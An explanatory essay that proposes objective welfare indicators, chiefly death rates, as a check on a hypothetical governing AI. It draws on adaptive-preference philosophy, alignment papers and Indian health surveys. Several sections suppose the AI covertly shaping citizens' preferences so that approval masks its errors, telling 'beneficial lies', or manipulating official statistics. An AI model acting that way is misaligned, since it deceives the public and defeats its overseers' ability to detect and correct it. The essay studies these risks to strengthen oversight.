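# Objective welfare indicators as a check on a governing AI that shapes preferences

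## Why public approval may not reveal a governing AI's errors

Objective welfare indicators are measures of people's condition, such as the death rate, that do not depend on what people want or how satisfied they feel. One proposed use is to catch the mistakes of a governing AI, an AI system that a society has entrusted with running many of its institutions. The proposal assumes that the system is broadly well-meaning but fallible. Even a competent and sincere system could have a value error, meaning a difference between what it pursues and what is in fact good for people or right. For example, it might give convenience slightly too much weight against safety.

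No country has handed over power on this scale. Albania has given the title of minister to an AI called Diella, but the German broadcaster DW found no evidence that it makes real decisions, and an IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". Another critic objected that an algorithm cannot answer to citizens as a minister does. The critic assumes that answering to citizens is how governments get corrected, which is usually true.

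### How approval corrects a government

Elected governments also make value errors, and the normal remedy is for people who dislike the results to object. Votes, ratings, complaints and reported satisfaction make up an approval signal, which officials and voters treat as evidence of how well people are governed.

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, estimated how much elections improve the performance of US governors who may serve two terms. In their model, some governors work hard whatever the incentives, and the rest work hard only if they want another term. Voters can't see a governor's type or effort, so they decide whether to re-elect him based on results, which depend partly on luck. The economists fitted the model to 5,549 job approval surveys from 32 states. They estimated that 52% of governors were of the hard-working type, and that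 the prospect of re-election led 27% of the others to work hard in their first term. *How Do Elections Affect Policy Outcomes?*, the Inter-American Development Bank's summary of the same research, reports that this incentive improves policy outcomes by 4.9%. Selection, meaning that voters tend to keep the better governors, adds an improvement of 2.9%. Selection would have a larger effect if no governors worked hard just to win re-election, because voters could then tell the two types apart more easily.

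In that study, Aruoba and colleagues measured each governor's performance by his approval rating. This is defensible because a governor has little control over what the people of his state want from life, but it would be much harder to defend for a ruler that had such control.

Approval can also fail to track people's welfare when nobody has such control. *The rise of COVID-19 cases is associated with support for world leaders* (Yam, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) examined about 1.4 million approval ratings of 11 heads of government over the first 120 days of 2020, and found that support rose as cases rose. The average swing was 14 points, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *COVID-19 shapes approval of leaders* (2020), and US governors gained 15 to 20. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky disputed the finding in *COVID-19 Cases Counts, Political Support, and Cointegration* (2020), pointing out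 that any two series that both climb over the same months will look related. The link vanished when he reduced the Hong Kong data to daily averages and allowed for the trend, but he did not re-test the other countries. Even if the result holds elsewhere, citizens may have been rewarding leaders for a good response to a disaster that the leaders did not cause. The case is therefore weak evidence that the public judged badly, though it illustrates how approval and sickness can rise together.

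### What changes when the AI shapes preferences

Preference shaping means changing what people want or approve of, whether or not anyone intends the change. A governing AI could do this by running the schools, choosing which news people see, and supplying the assistant that many of them talk to every day. It could also do it unintentionally, by keeping whatever policies raised its approval ratings. Some of those policies would raise ratings by improving people's lives and others by making people easier to please, and the ratings would not show which were which.

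Political theorists recognized this problem long before people worried about AI. Steven Lukes (2012), in an encyclopedia entry on power, starts with the simple case where two parties want different things and one prevails. Power can also keep a grievance off the agenda, so that no open conflict occurs. It can also lead people, intentionally or not, to want what the powerful want them to want, which may leave no grievance to suppress. An observer who then finds general agreement cannot tell from that alone whether it is genuine. Even without anyone's prompting, people may limit their desires to what seems possible, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

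The political scientist James Scott disputed how often this happens. According to Lukes, Scott argued that slaves, serfs and prisoners mostly pretend to consent in order to survive, and voice their dissent out of their masters' sight. If Scott is right, the remedy may be better ways of hearing dissent, such as secret ballots, anonymous surveys and protection for critics, but none of these helps when people are sincerely content.

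Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put the difficulty into mathematical form. Let x stand for the state of the world, θ for what people want and b for what they believe. The AI takes an action a, and m describes how it presents information and options. Then the next state of all three depends on everything in the present one:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn from a probability distribution. The AI's conduct is on the right-hand side and people's wants are on the left, which means that the AI's conduct can affect what people want next. An approval rating depends on x, θ and b, so it could rise because the world got better, because people's wants changed, or because they came to see the facts more favorably. A death count depends directly on x alone. People's wants still affect it over time, through what they eat or whether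 they see a doctor, but changing what people want or believe doesn't change how many have already died.

This problem is serious even for a well-meaning AI. Elections discipline politicians partly through fear of losing office. A well-meaning AI may not need that discipline, but it does need information from the public about where it has gone wrong. If it has shaped the preferences behind its approval ratings, it will sincerely take 85% approval as confirmation that its values are right.

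People may also stop complaining because they don't understand what is harming them, even if their preferences haven't changed. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants, as a stand-in for an AI far more intelligent than the people it serves. In one scenario, the humans breed anteaters so they can enjoy killing them in the ants' defence, and some ants get eaten. The ants could not object to the anteater farm because they could not understand what it is. Even a smaller gap in understanding could leave people injured without knowing whom to blame. They could still count deaths without this understanding, although the count alone would not explain them.

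### What counts as an error

Whether people are worse off in such a society depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main answers. Hedonism holds that a person's well-being is the balance of her pleasant experiences over her unpleasant ones. Desire theory holds that her well-being consists in getting what she wants. Objective-list theory holds that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants them.

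Objective indicators are useful to desire theorists and hedonists as well as to objective-list theorists. On the objective-list view, a health statistic can measure a part of well-being itself. Everyone else can treat the same statistic as evidence of well-being. A desire theorist may deny that health is good in itself but still observe that people must be alive and reasonably well to get most of what they want, such as finishing a piece of work or seeing their children grow up. A jump in deaths is then a sign that many desires have gone unfulfilled. Hedonists can reason the same way, since illness causes suffering and death prevents further enjoyment.

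Early death can be misleading evidence that people didn't get what they wanted. Someone who refuses a treatment on religious grounds may die early but still have got what she wanted most. A powerful enough AI could also weaken the link between early death and unsatisfied desires across a whole population by making people care less about long life. The simplest desire theory gives a satisfied desire the same weight wherever it came from, so its defenders would have to say that these people lost less by dying early. Those who discount desires the AI planted can still treat the early deaths as a bad sign. The evidential reading therefore requires fewer philosophical commitments than the objective-list reading, but it still requires some.

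### The proposal

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) comes close to stating the idea in general form. Ruan argues that when an AI system can change what people prefer, their purchases and engagement are no longer enough to show that they are better off, and that the stronger the system's influence, the greater the need for "independent measures of well-being". Ruan would keep people's own reports as one source among several. Applied to government, the proposal is to track objective indicators alongside public approval and investigate when the two diverge.

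Such an indicator will catch a value error only under four conditions.

1. The error moves the indicator. Neglect of preventive medicine should eventually appear in the death rate. A habit of flattering the nation in history lessons probably won't.
2. Preference shaping does not move the indicator. Self-rated health fails here, because an AI could persuade sick people that they feel fine. Deaths do much better, though not perfectly, since persuasion can change how people behave. The dangerous case is persuasion that pushes the figure in whichever direction hides the error.
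3. Those who collect the figures report them truthfully. This is a real worry if the governing AI also runs the statistical office.
4. Someone is able and willing to act on them. That person needs the authority to overrule the AI or change it.

Preference shaping can also weaken citizens' willingness to act on welfare indicators. Suppose accurate, public figures show that life expectancy is falling, but the citizens who read them have come to feel that a somewhat shorter life is acceptable if it is pleasant. The indicator has detected the decline, but no one acts on it. A partial defence is to agree, before the AI has had much influence, which changes in the indicators will trigger an inquiry and who will conduct it.

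### An invented example

Suppose a country of 10 million people puts an AI in charge. Over the AI's first years, approval of the government rises from 70% to 85%, while annual deaths rise from 80,000 to 90,000.

Could the extra deaths be luck? If people die independently of one another, the number of deaths in a year varies by chance with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. The square root of 80,000 is about 283. An increase of 10,000 is some 35 times as large, so the rise is real. (Deaths are not quite independent, because influenza and heat waves kill many people at once. But an epidemic is a cause, and the point of this calculation is only to rule out having no cause at all.)

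The calculation does not identify the cause. The population may have aged, in which case more people would die even if care improved at every age. The registry may have begun recording deaths it used to miss. There may have been an epidemic that any government would have struggled with. Or the AI may have moved money from emergency wards to home services that people like more but that save fewer lives. To tell whether the AI was to blame, investigators would have to compare deaths by age, cause and district, and look at similar countries that the AI does not run.

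The approval figure is just as ambiguous. The additional dead make up 0.1% of the population, so even if all of them had been critics, their deaths could not explain a 15-point gain. Preference shaping, higher incomes or shorter queues might explain it. Most people have not lost anyone to whatever caused the additional deaths, and they may be accurately reporting that their own lives have improved. The divergence between approval and mortality is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the AI shaped people's preferences.

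The same arithmetic limits what the check can find. The difference between two annual totals of around 80,000 deaths has a standard deviation of about 400, so an error that caused fewer than about 800 deaths a year would be hard to distinguish from chance. Smaller groups therefore need their own figures. In a minority of 50,000 people with the same death rate, about 400 would die in a normal year, with a standard deviation of about 20. An error that doubled their deaths would be obvious in the minority's own figures but too small to detect in the national total.

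### Check and target

The discussion so far treats the death rate as a check, meaning an indicator used to detect errors rather than as the goal of policy. A target is an indicator that the governing system tries to improve or is rewarded for improving. The same indicator can serve as both, and some proposals would use it as both. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes "Flourishing Metrics", covering areas such as health, financial resilience and social trust, both as criteria of success for AI and as tools for observing its effects.

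Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to be judged by outcomes instead of approval, but they warn that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. For example, overstating how well a treatment works could improve outcomes by getting more patients to take it. They propose making honesty a constraint on how the system pursues outcomes, so that no improvement in outcomes can justify a lie. A governing AI with the death rate as its target would have the same incentive to lie, but to a whole country, and it could also manipulate the figure by changing how deaths are attributed to causes.

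Keeping an indicator as a check reduces this danger but does not remove it. If people retrain the AI each time deaths go up, they are rewarding it for low reported deaths, even if unintentionally. This leads to the first objection to the proposal, that indicators tend to stop tracking what they stood for once somebody optimizes them (Goodhart pressure). The second is that people disagree about what to measure, so any list of indicators imposes some people's idea of a good life on others. The third is that some grave errors would not change any indicator, as when people stay healthy and prosperous while gradually losing any real say in how their society runs.

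## Philosophical arguments that contentment can mislead

The standard example of an adaptive preference is La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable against utilitarianism, the family of theories that judge policies by the total well-being they produce. On the desire theory of well-being, which many utilitarians accept, keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't make him worse off, since he doesn't want them. But Elster pointed out in an earlier essay, also called *Sour grapes*, that the fox thinks the grapes are sour because he is convinced he can't have them. His not wanting them is therefore a poor justification for keeping them from him.

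The general argument has four steps.

1. Suppose officials judge a policy by how far people's wants are satisfied.
2. People tend to stop wanting what they cannot get.
3. A policy that denies people something may therefore, after a while, leave no unsatisfied want behind.
4. Since the denial itself removed the want, the absence of the want is not good evidence that the denial did no harm.

The share of a person's wants that are satisfied can rise even as she loses things. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has six of them, so 60% of her wants are satisfied. If she stops wanting three of the four she lacks, the share rises to 86% (six of seven), although nothing in her life has improved. If she then loses one of the six and stops wanting both that and the last thing she lacked, 100% of her wants are satisfied, although she now has five things instead of six.

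Counting her satisfied wants, instead of measuring the share of her wants that are satisfied, would reveal that loss. But the count can also suggest a gain where there is none. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined being given an addictive drug that brings no pleasure, along with a free supply for life. The addict satisfies a strong desire for the drug every morning, so the count keeps rising, but it is hard to believe that he is better off.

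The argument doesn't show that the fox is worse off without the grapes, or that contented people are generally fooling themselves.

### Three accounts of what goes wrong

Elster argued that adaptive preferences are faulty because of how they arise. On his account, wanting something unattainable is a strain, and people relieve it by ceasing to want the thing, without noticing that they have done so. He thought that deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, was different and could be compatible with autonomy. He also observed that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options return. If a villager says she prefers village life but leaves as soon as a road to the city opens, her preference was probably adaptive. If she chooses the village after living in both places, her preference probably reflects what she has learned about herself.

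In several works of the 1980s, Amartya Sen argued that contentment can hide deprivation. Someone who has been poor for decades may learn to enjoy small comforts and keep her hopes realistic, because constant grief would make life unbearable. Sen did not think this foolish, but he objected to measuring deprivation by pleasure or desire, which understates it most for the people who have had longest to get used to it. He proposed assessing capabilities instead, meaning the real opportunities people have to do or be things they have reason to value, and he used death rates as part of his evidence.

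Martha Nussbaum emphasizes injustice. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that any defense of universal norms must treat some objects of desire as more important than others, and that some existing preferences are "bad bases for social policy". Her list of central capabilities includes many things that people throughout history have preferred to deny women or grant them unequally. Her argument therefore applies to the preferences of people who deny women these things as well as to those of the women who put up with it.

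Nussbaum gives the example of malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government education program reached them. They then began to demand clean water and other services. An official who looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that the program had failed.

An investigator would need different things to apply each of the three accounts. Elster's requires a history of the preference, which is hard to get for one person and harder for a whole country. Nussbaum's requires a view about what people are entitled to. Sen's often requires only facts about people's present condition, so it most directly supports using objective indicators as a check.

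### Is adaptation really the problem?

Giving up a hopeless desire is often sensible. A man of 40 who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has adapted his preferences to his limits, and few people would think he needs help. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if she reflected on it, even if she never has.

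The standards people use to reflect on their preferences are also shaped by their upbringing and surroundings. A woman brought up to believe that wives should eat last may think it over carefully and still agree. A defender of Bruckner can answer that outside influences shape everyone's standards, so requiring standards free of influence would discredit all preferences. That seems right for people who grew up with conflicting views from parents, teachers, friends and books. It is less reassuring if a single AI supplied most of the ideas and standards they use to reflect.

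Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that adaptation is a red herring. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but holds that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. The case of two mothers who don't want their daughters to go to school shows the appeal of this view. One formed this preference because there was no school, while the other lives next door to a good school and got the idea from a book. If the first mother's preference is a bad basis for policy, so is the second's, even though only the first is adaptive.

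Eftekhari replies in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* that some of these preferences do involve a distinctive mistake, because people change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference. For example, a man who wanted a promotion because he valued success might fail to get it, then say he values success as much as ever while using the word to mean a quiet life. This would explain why only some adaptation is suspect. But it would be of little practical help to a government, because if a survey asked the man whether he was successful, he would say yes.

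Dorsey's argument is persuasive about what makes a preference bad, but it does little to weaken the case for the check, because that case is about evidence. A bathroom scale that resets itself to show 70 kilos every morning might be right on a given day, but its owner can't use it to find out whether he has gained weight. Likewise, if approval returns to the same level whatever happens to people, it carries little information about what happened to them, even if all their preferences are rational and worthy of respect.

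A different objection is that the people in the standard examples never adapted at all. Harriet Baber argues that the deprived women Nussbaum describes do not prefer the conditions of their lives, and would choose otherwise if they had better options and knew about them. They are making the best of a bad situation. Ordinary opinion gives her some support. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of what lay people think about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her but tended to see those attitudes as rational and free. (Lay people could be wrong about this, of course.)

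If Baber is right, reports of contentment often mislead because people are asked the wrong question. A woman who says she is satisfied with her marriage might also say she would leave if she had an income and somewhere to live. Better questions would then reveal many complaints without requiring a list of what is good for people, but only while people still wish for something better.

### The charge of paternalism

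Critics often complain that the concept of adaptive preferences lets educated outsiders tell poor women that they don't know what they want. Serene Khader, writing about development work, tries to keep the concept while avoiding the insult. For her, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if she could probably be persuaded to change it after thinking it over and experiencing better conditions. Khader argues that development workers who suspect such a preference should discuss it with the person. Their suspicion doesn't imply that she is incapable of running her own life, and it doesn't entitle anyone to overrule her.

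Judging that someone's contentment is misleading still requires an idea of flourishing, which somebody has to supply. Terlazzo (2014) raises this objection to Nussbaum in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*. Perfectionism is the view that policy may rest on a particular conception of the good life. Nussbaum's best answer is that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free not to use them. For example, a person with enough food can still choose to fast, a choice that a person without food doesn't have.

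The charge of paternalism has less force against a check than against a policy of overriding people's wishes. The check constrains the AI, and it leads first to an inquiry. If the inquiry finds that people knew what they were doing and had good alternatives, nobody needs to change anything. Quietly adjusting what people want is also more paternalistic than comparing their death rates. Still, whoever runs the inquiry could easily go from finding that people are dying younger to deciding that they must be stopped, so it matters what the check can get wrong.

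### Disability and false alarms

A person can score low on an objective indicator and still have a life that is going well. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% reported an excellent or good quality of life, although most outside observers would have expected their daily lives to be undesirable. The researchers concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people, both for those who rated it good and for those who rated it poor. Because the study was built around interviews, its figure is better evidence that such lives are common than of their exact frequency.

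*What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports an earlier finding that over 70% of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, though most had some remaining disability. Such ratings also help predict who will return to work after a stroke, so it would be a mistake to discard self-reports just because an AI could one day corrupt them.

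Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who defends the view that being disabled is not in itself bad for a person, objects that explaining disabled people's contentment as sour grapes is circular. To classify a disabled person's contentment as a result of adapting to something bad, one must already have decided that disability is bad, which is the question the person's testimony was meant to help settle.

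Experience of hardship might itself distort someone's testimony, as it may have for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who had plenty of experience of malnutrition but little of adequate nutrition. But someone who becomes disabled at 30 has lived in both conditions, like the villager who has tried the city, while most non-disabled people have lived in only one. That is a reason to give the testimony of people disabled in adulthood more weight than the guesses of observers. This reason applies less to people disabled from birth, who also know only one of the conditions at first hand, though they know it much better than the observers do.

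Psychologists have studied whether the disagreement arises because disabled people use the rating scales differently, for instance by comparing themselves with others in poor health. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, which reviews this research, says that such rescaling happens but cannot be the main explanation. Healthy people also misjudge what being disabled would be like, because they concentrate on the parts of life that would change, forget the parts that would not, and underestimate how well people adjust.

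There is contrary evidence. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites earlier research in which becoming disabled lowered people's well-being, sometimes for the long term. In that research, well-being fell more steeply among people disabled when young or old than among those disabled in mid-life. A Korean study, *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults*, describes disabled people's happiness and life satisfaction as significantly lower than other people's.

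These findings are compatible with Albrecht and Devlieger's. If 54% of one group and 75% of another say that their lives are good, the first group is doing worse on average, but most of its members are still doing well. An indicator can therefore be informative about a population and still be wrong about most of its members. This is a reason to use objective indicators to detect changes across large groups, and a strong reason not to use them to decide whose life is worth living or which patients to treat.

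A warning that people are doing badly may be correct and still suggest the wrong remedy. The Korean study also describes stigma, discrimination and unequal treatment. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) uses a Swiss survey of 18,760 people to examine how personal and environmental circumstances are related to perceived health. If disabled people are less happy because they can't get into buildings or find employers willing to hire them, an AI that responds by spending everything on cures has mistaken the cause.

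Some indicators get worse because conditions have improved. Suppose better stroke care saves 1,000 people a year, 800 of whom are left with a disability. Deaths fall, but the number of disabled people grows. An overseer who watched only disability would report a failure, even if most of the survivors were glad to be alive. The death rate is the safer indicator here, though it can also give false alarms.

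### People who choose a shorter life

Some people knowingly risk or give up years of life for other things they value. Firefighters and mountaineers accept a risk of early death. Patients sometimes refuse a treatment that would extend their lives by a few months because it would leave them too exhausted to work or see friends. Researchers began measuring quality of life partly because of cases like this, where a treatment succeeds by medical measures but doesn't benefit the patient.

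Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, studied how Dutch patients with ALS, a disease of the motor nerves that kills half of people within three years of diagnosis, decided about feeding tubes. They interviewed 11 patients and drew on a colleague's material about 28 more. Some refused a tube because they felt it disfigured their bodies, while others didn't care how it looked. Those who refused for this reason were willing to turn down a possible medical benefit over a concern that would not appear in any health statistic, though research had not settled whether the tube prolongs life.

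The hospital had also planned a trial in which doctors would choose the timing of the tube for some patients. The trial never took place because patients would not risk giving up that choice by enrolling. They evidently cared a great deal about who decided, and a comparison of survival times would have missed this too.

Such choices could cause a large false alarm. In the invented country of 10 million people, about 80,000 die each year. Suppose the AI starts giving dying patients honest information about burdensome treatments, and as a result a quarter of those who die each year, 20,000 people, die three months earlier than they would have. During the changeover, the record would show about 5,000 extra deaths, three months' worth for this group. That is nearly 18 times the standard deviation of about 283, too large an increase to attribute to chance, even though the AI may have helped these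 patients.

In this example the annual total then drops back to about 80,000, because the change only made some deaths happen earlier. Average length of life stays about three weeks lower. Investigators could recognize the pattern, since the additional deaths would occur among terminally ill people whose medical records showed that they were offered treatment and refused it. The offer is important evidence because the death figures might look identical if the AI had withdrawn the treatment instead, and then the check would have found a real error.

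### How the argument entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Much of the field took human preferences as the target, and so inherited the fox's problem, that people may stop wanting what they cannot have. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticized this approach, which they called preferentist. On the preferentist view, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximize expected utility, and an aligned AI satisfies its user's preferences or, where it serves many people, their combined preferences. They objected that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. They also pointed out that expected utility theory provides no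 basis for judging which preferences are acceptable.

One formula they discuss shows why choices can hide deprivation from a machine. Many systems that learn from human behavior assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is how good she expects the option to be for her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose 95% of women stay with a violent husband when the only alternative is destitution. With β set to 1, the formula implies that staying is better than leaving by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units. Raising or lowering both values by 100 would predict the same choices, so the choices can't show whether either option is good. An AI that learned only from them could correctly infer that the women prefer to stay without detecting that they are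 in trouble.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. They wanted many systems serving different purposes, rather than one powerful system aligned with the preferences of all humanity. Role-based standards could forbid a governing AI to manipulate citizens, regardless of what the citizens later came to think about the manipulation. But if people renegotiate the standards every few years under the AI's influence, the standards will again depend on preferences the AI has shaped.

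In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change what people want and try to say which changes are allowed. They offer an equation for how preferences evolve and five constraints on the AI's influence. The AI should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should still endorse the course of events at the end. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

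The endorsement requirement has the same weakness as Bruckner's test. Kanwal and Tran measure a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events using θ_T, her preferences at the final time T. If the AI has shaped θ_T, she may endorse everything that led up to it. They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period, which would help if the period began early enough.

The limit on influence does more to address preference shaping. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with her expected preferences under some baseline policy:

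Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under the AI], E[θ_t under the baseline])

The function d measures the distance between the two. The AI must keep Δ(t) below a ceiling at every moment and keep its sum over the whole period within a budget B. The sum penalizes lasting changes. A gap of 0.1 that lasts for 100 steps uses 10 units of the budget, the same as a gap of 1 that lasts for 10 steps.

Applying this to a whole country would be hard, because nobody can observe what its citizens would have wanted without the AI. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. For example, a strict limit on influence might have ruled out the program that taught the women in Andhra Pradesh about their own malnutrition.

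Objective indicators would also fit naturally into their paper's model. The AI's ultimate goal there is a person's true well-being, which includes objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfaction. The AI estimates that well-being from her behavior, feedback and language. Like approval ratings, all three depend on what she wants and believes, so death records and medical measurements would be useful additions.

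### Adaptation without a shaper, and with one

Is it worse for a powerful agent to shape people's preferences than for people to adapt to hardship by themselves? Elster distinguished manipulation by others from adaptation, and doubted that rulers could often deliberately make people want what suited the rulers. That doubt was reasonable in 1983, when no ruler could talk privately with every citizen every day, but a governing AI might be able to.

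Kanwal and Tran observe that deliberately shaping preferences is not always objectionable. Schools try to make children fair-minded, and health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. Ben Colburn's view of adaptive preferences suggests that shaping is objectionable when it is covert. He thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning influence that works only while the person is unaware of it. On that view, an AI that secretly made people content with worse healthcare would wrong them, while one that argued openly for a cheaper health service might not.

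People usually adapt to hardship only after it has hurt them. If a government closes rural clinics, patients complain for a year or two, and approval dips long enough for someone to notice. A preference-shaping AI could prevent this dip by preparing people beforehand, for instance with months of stories about unnecessary treatment. Ordinary adaptation is also uneven, and the people who never get used to the change keep complaining. An AI that talks to each person separately could concentrate on them. In both cases, approval no longer provides early warnings, so objective indicators become more valuable.

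Restoring people's options is a good way to expose ordinary adaptation. If villagers said they were content without clean water but take it when officials offer it, their earlier contentment was misleading. This suggests tracking what people have access to as well as how long they live. Tracking access would also rule out many of the false alarms, such as ALS patients who refuse a feeding tube, because they have been offered one.

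The test can fail when an AI has shaped the preferences, because they can persist even when the options are open. Suppose the clinics stay open and treatment is free, but citizens decline it because years of conversation with the AI have convinced them that a long life is overrated. They die earlier, after a refusal that looks as free and informed as that of the ALS patients. The indicator would show the additional deaths. To judge whether the refusals were mistaken, investigators would also need to know what these people wanted before the AI influenced them, or what similar people with much less exposure to it want.

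## What death records and physical measures have revealed

If Sen is right that people get used to deprivation, their reports of their own health should sometimes disagree with medical measurements and death records. Most of the evidence comes from India, where conditions vary greatly between states.

### Bihar, Kerala and the United States

In *Health* (2002), Sen compared reported illness with life expectancy across Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and highest life expectancy, about 74 years. Its people also reported far more illness than those of any other state, even when he compared people of the same age. Bihar had low life expectancy, very poor schools and clinics, and some of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralites, disease by disease. A ranking based on self-reports would therefore make Bihar the healthiest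 of the three and the United States the least healthy.

Sen's explanation was that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognizing their own illnesses. Someone who grows up among many sick people and few clinics may take a treatable symptom for a normal part of life. He did not reject self-reports altogether, and wrote that if a person feels pain, no outside observer can sensibly deny it.

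Another possible explanation is that good medical care keeps sick people alive. A healthier state may then really contain more people with chronic diseases at any given age, just as better stroke care increases the number of disabled survivors. In that case, Keralites and Biharis might both be reporting accurately.

Sen's other well-known example comes from Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), a study of an area near Calcutta in the year after the Bengal famine. Widowers were far more likely than widows to describe their health as poor or indifferent, although Sen thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived. The example doesn't prove much by itself, because the widowers may have been older or really in worse health, and nobody can tell from the answers.

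Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, suggested why a deprived woman might not complain. Other scholars had observed that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her whole family's welfare. Some inferred that the idea of personal welfare didn't apply in such societies. Sen replied that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she thinks of herself as having separate interests. He added that a woman who doesn't think of herself this way is less likely to demand her share of food and medicine, so the lack of complaint helps the inequality last.

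### Do poorer Indians report less illness?

*Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) used three national surveys of India from 1995 to 2004 and found that people with no education reported worse health than the most educated. If deprivation stopped people noticing illness, we might also expect the most deprived people within a country to report the least. The difference appeared on all four measures studied: any illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and self-rated poor health. The researchers concluded that self-reports deserve more trust than Sen's followers had given them.

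This is a good reason to keep using self-reports, but it is weaker evidence against Sen's explanation, because under-reporting can shrink a difference without reversing it. Suppose 60% of uneducated people and 30% of educated people are ill, but the uneducated notice only half of their illnesses while the educated notice 90%. A survey would find illness in 30% of the first group and 27% of the second. The uneducated would correctly appear sicker, but by 3 percentage points instead of 30.

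*Wealth related inequalities in self reported morbidity* (2015) found a pattern closer to Sen's in the two states he had compared. For every 1,000 people, the survey recorded 26 acute and 19 chronic illnesses in Bihar, compared with 89 acute and 123 chronic illnesses in Kerala. In both states, reported illness rose steadily from the poorest fifth to the richest. The odds of reporting an illness were 2.52 times as high in the richest group as in the poorest in Bihar, and 1.66 times as high in Kerala.

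This study used 2004 data from a survey that Subramanian and colleagues also used, so the two results probably differ because one team compared levels of education across India and the other compared levels of wealth within two states. Both results could be right. For example, lack of schooling may lead to dangerous work that makes people ill, while wealth pays for the doctor who tells a patient that he has diabetes.

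The Bihar-Kerala study also gave an alternative to Sen's explanation. As countries develop, chronic diseases such as heart disease replace infections as the main cause of ill health, and this change tends to happen first among the rich. The rich in Bihar may therefore report more chronic illness because they have more of it. The researchers thought that this difference in actual illness mattered most early in the change, and that differences in awareness, which Sen had emphasized, became important later. Sen's explanation would then fit the gap between rich and poor in Kerala better than the one in Bihar.

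### Testing people for the disease

To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know who is actually ill. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) used a 2010 survey of 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in four states. Interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure, then took three readings. Onur and Velamuri counted people as having high blood pressure if their average reading was above 140 for the first number or 90 for the second.

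| State | Said they had high blood pressure | Had it when tested | Share of those who had it who said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |

People in Kerala were eleven times as likely as people in Rajasthan to report high blood pressure, but their blood pressure readings were less likely to be high. This supports Sen on comparisons between states, at least for this disease, although the survey did not include Bihar and covered only two districts in each state.

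The self-reported and measured rates of high blood pressure in Kerala match by accident. Out of 1,000 Keralites, about 330 had high readings, but some 190 of them said they didn't have the condition. About 190 others said they had it but tested normal, which brought the self-reported total back to about 330. Some of this second group may have been taking medicine that worked, in which case their answers were right.

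Across all four states, 17% of people said they had high blood pressure, but 43% had it when tested. When Onur and Velamuri raised the threshold to 160 over 100, the tested figure fell to 17%, matching the reported one. But 76% of the people above the new threshold had said they did not have the condition. An overseer who compared only the totals would have thought the survey was accurate.

High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and the question was about diagnosis. A man in Rajasthan who said no was probably telling the truth, since no one had ever told him he had it. His answer is evidence that he lacked information, not that he had lowered his standards. Onur and Velamuri also point out that their overall gap of 26 percentage points is close to an earlier estimate for England, so people don't have to be very poor to be unaware of this disease. Similarly, the ants could not object to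 the anteater farm because they didn't understand what it was. A physical measurement can reveal harm whether people lack information or have lowered their standards, but the remedies differ. Someone who lacks information may need only a test and an explanation, while someone who has come to regard illness as normal may not want treatment even after the test.

The gap was even larger for lung disease, which 4% reported having and 43% tested positive for. That result is less reliable because only 577 people had valid breathing tests.

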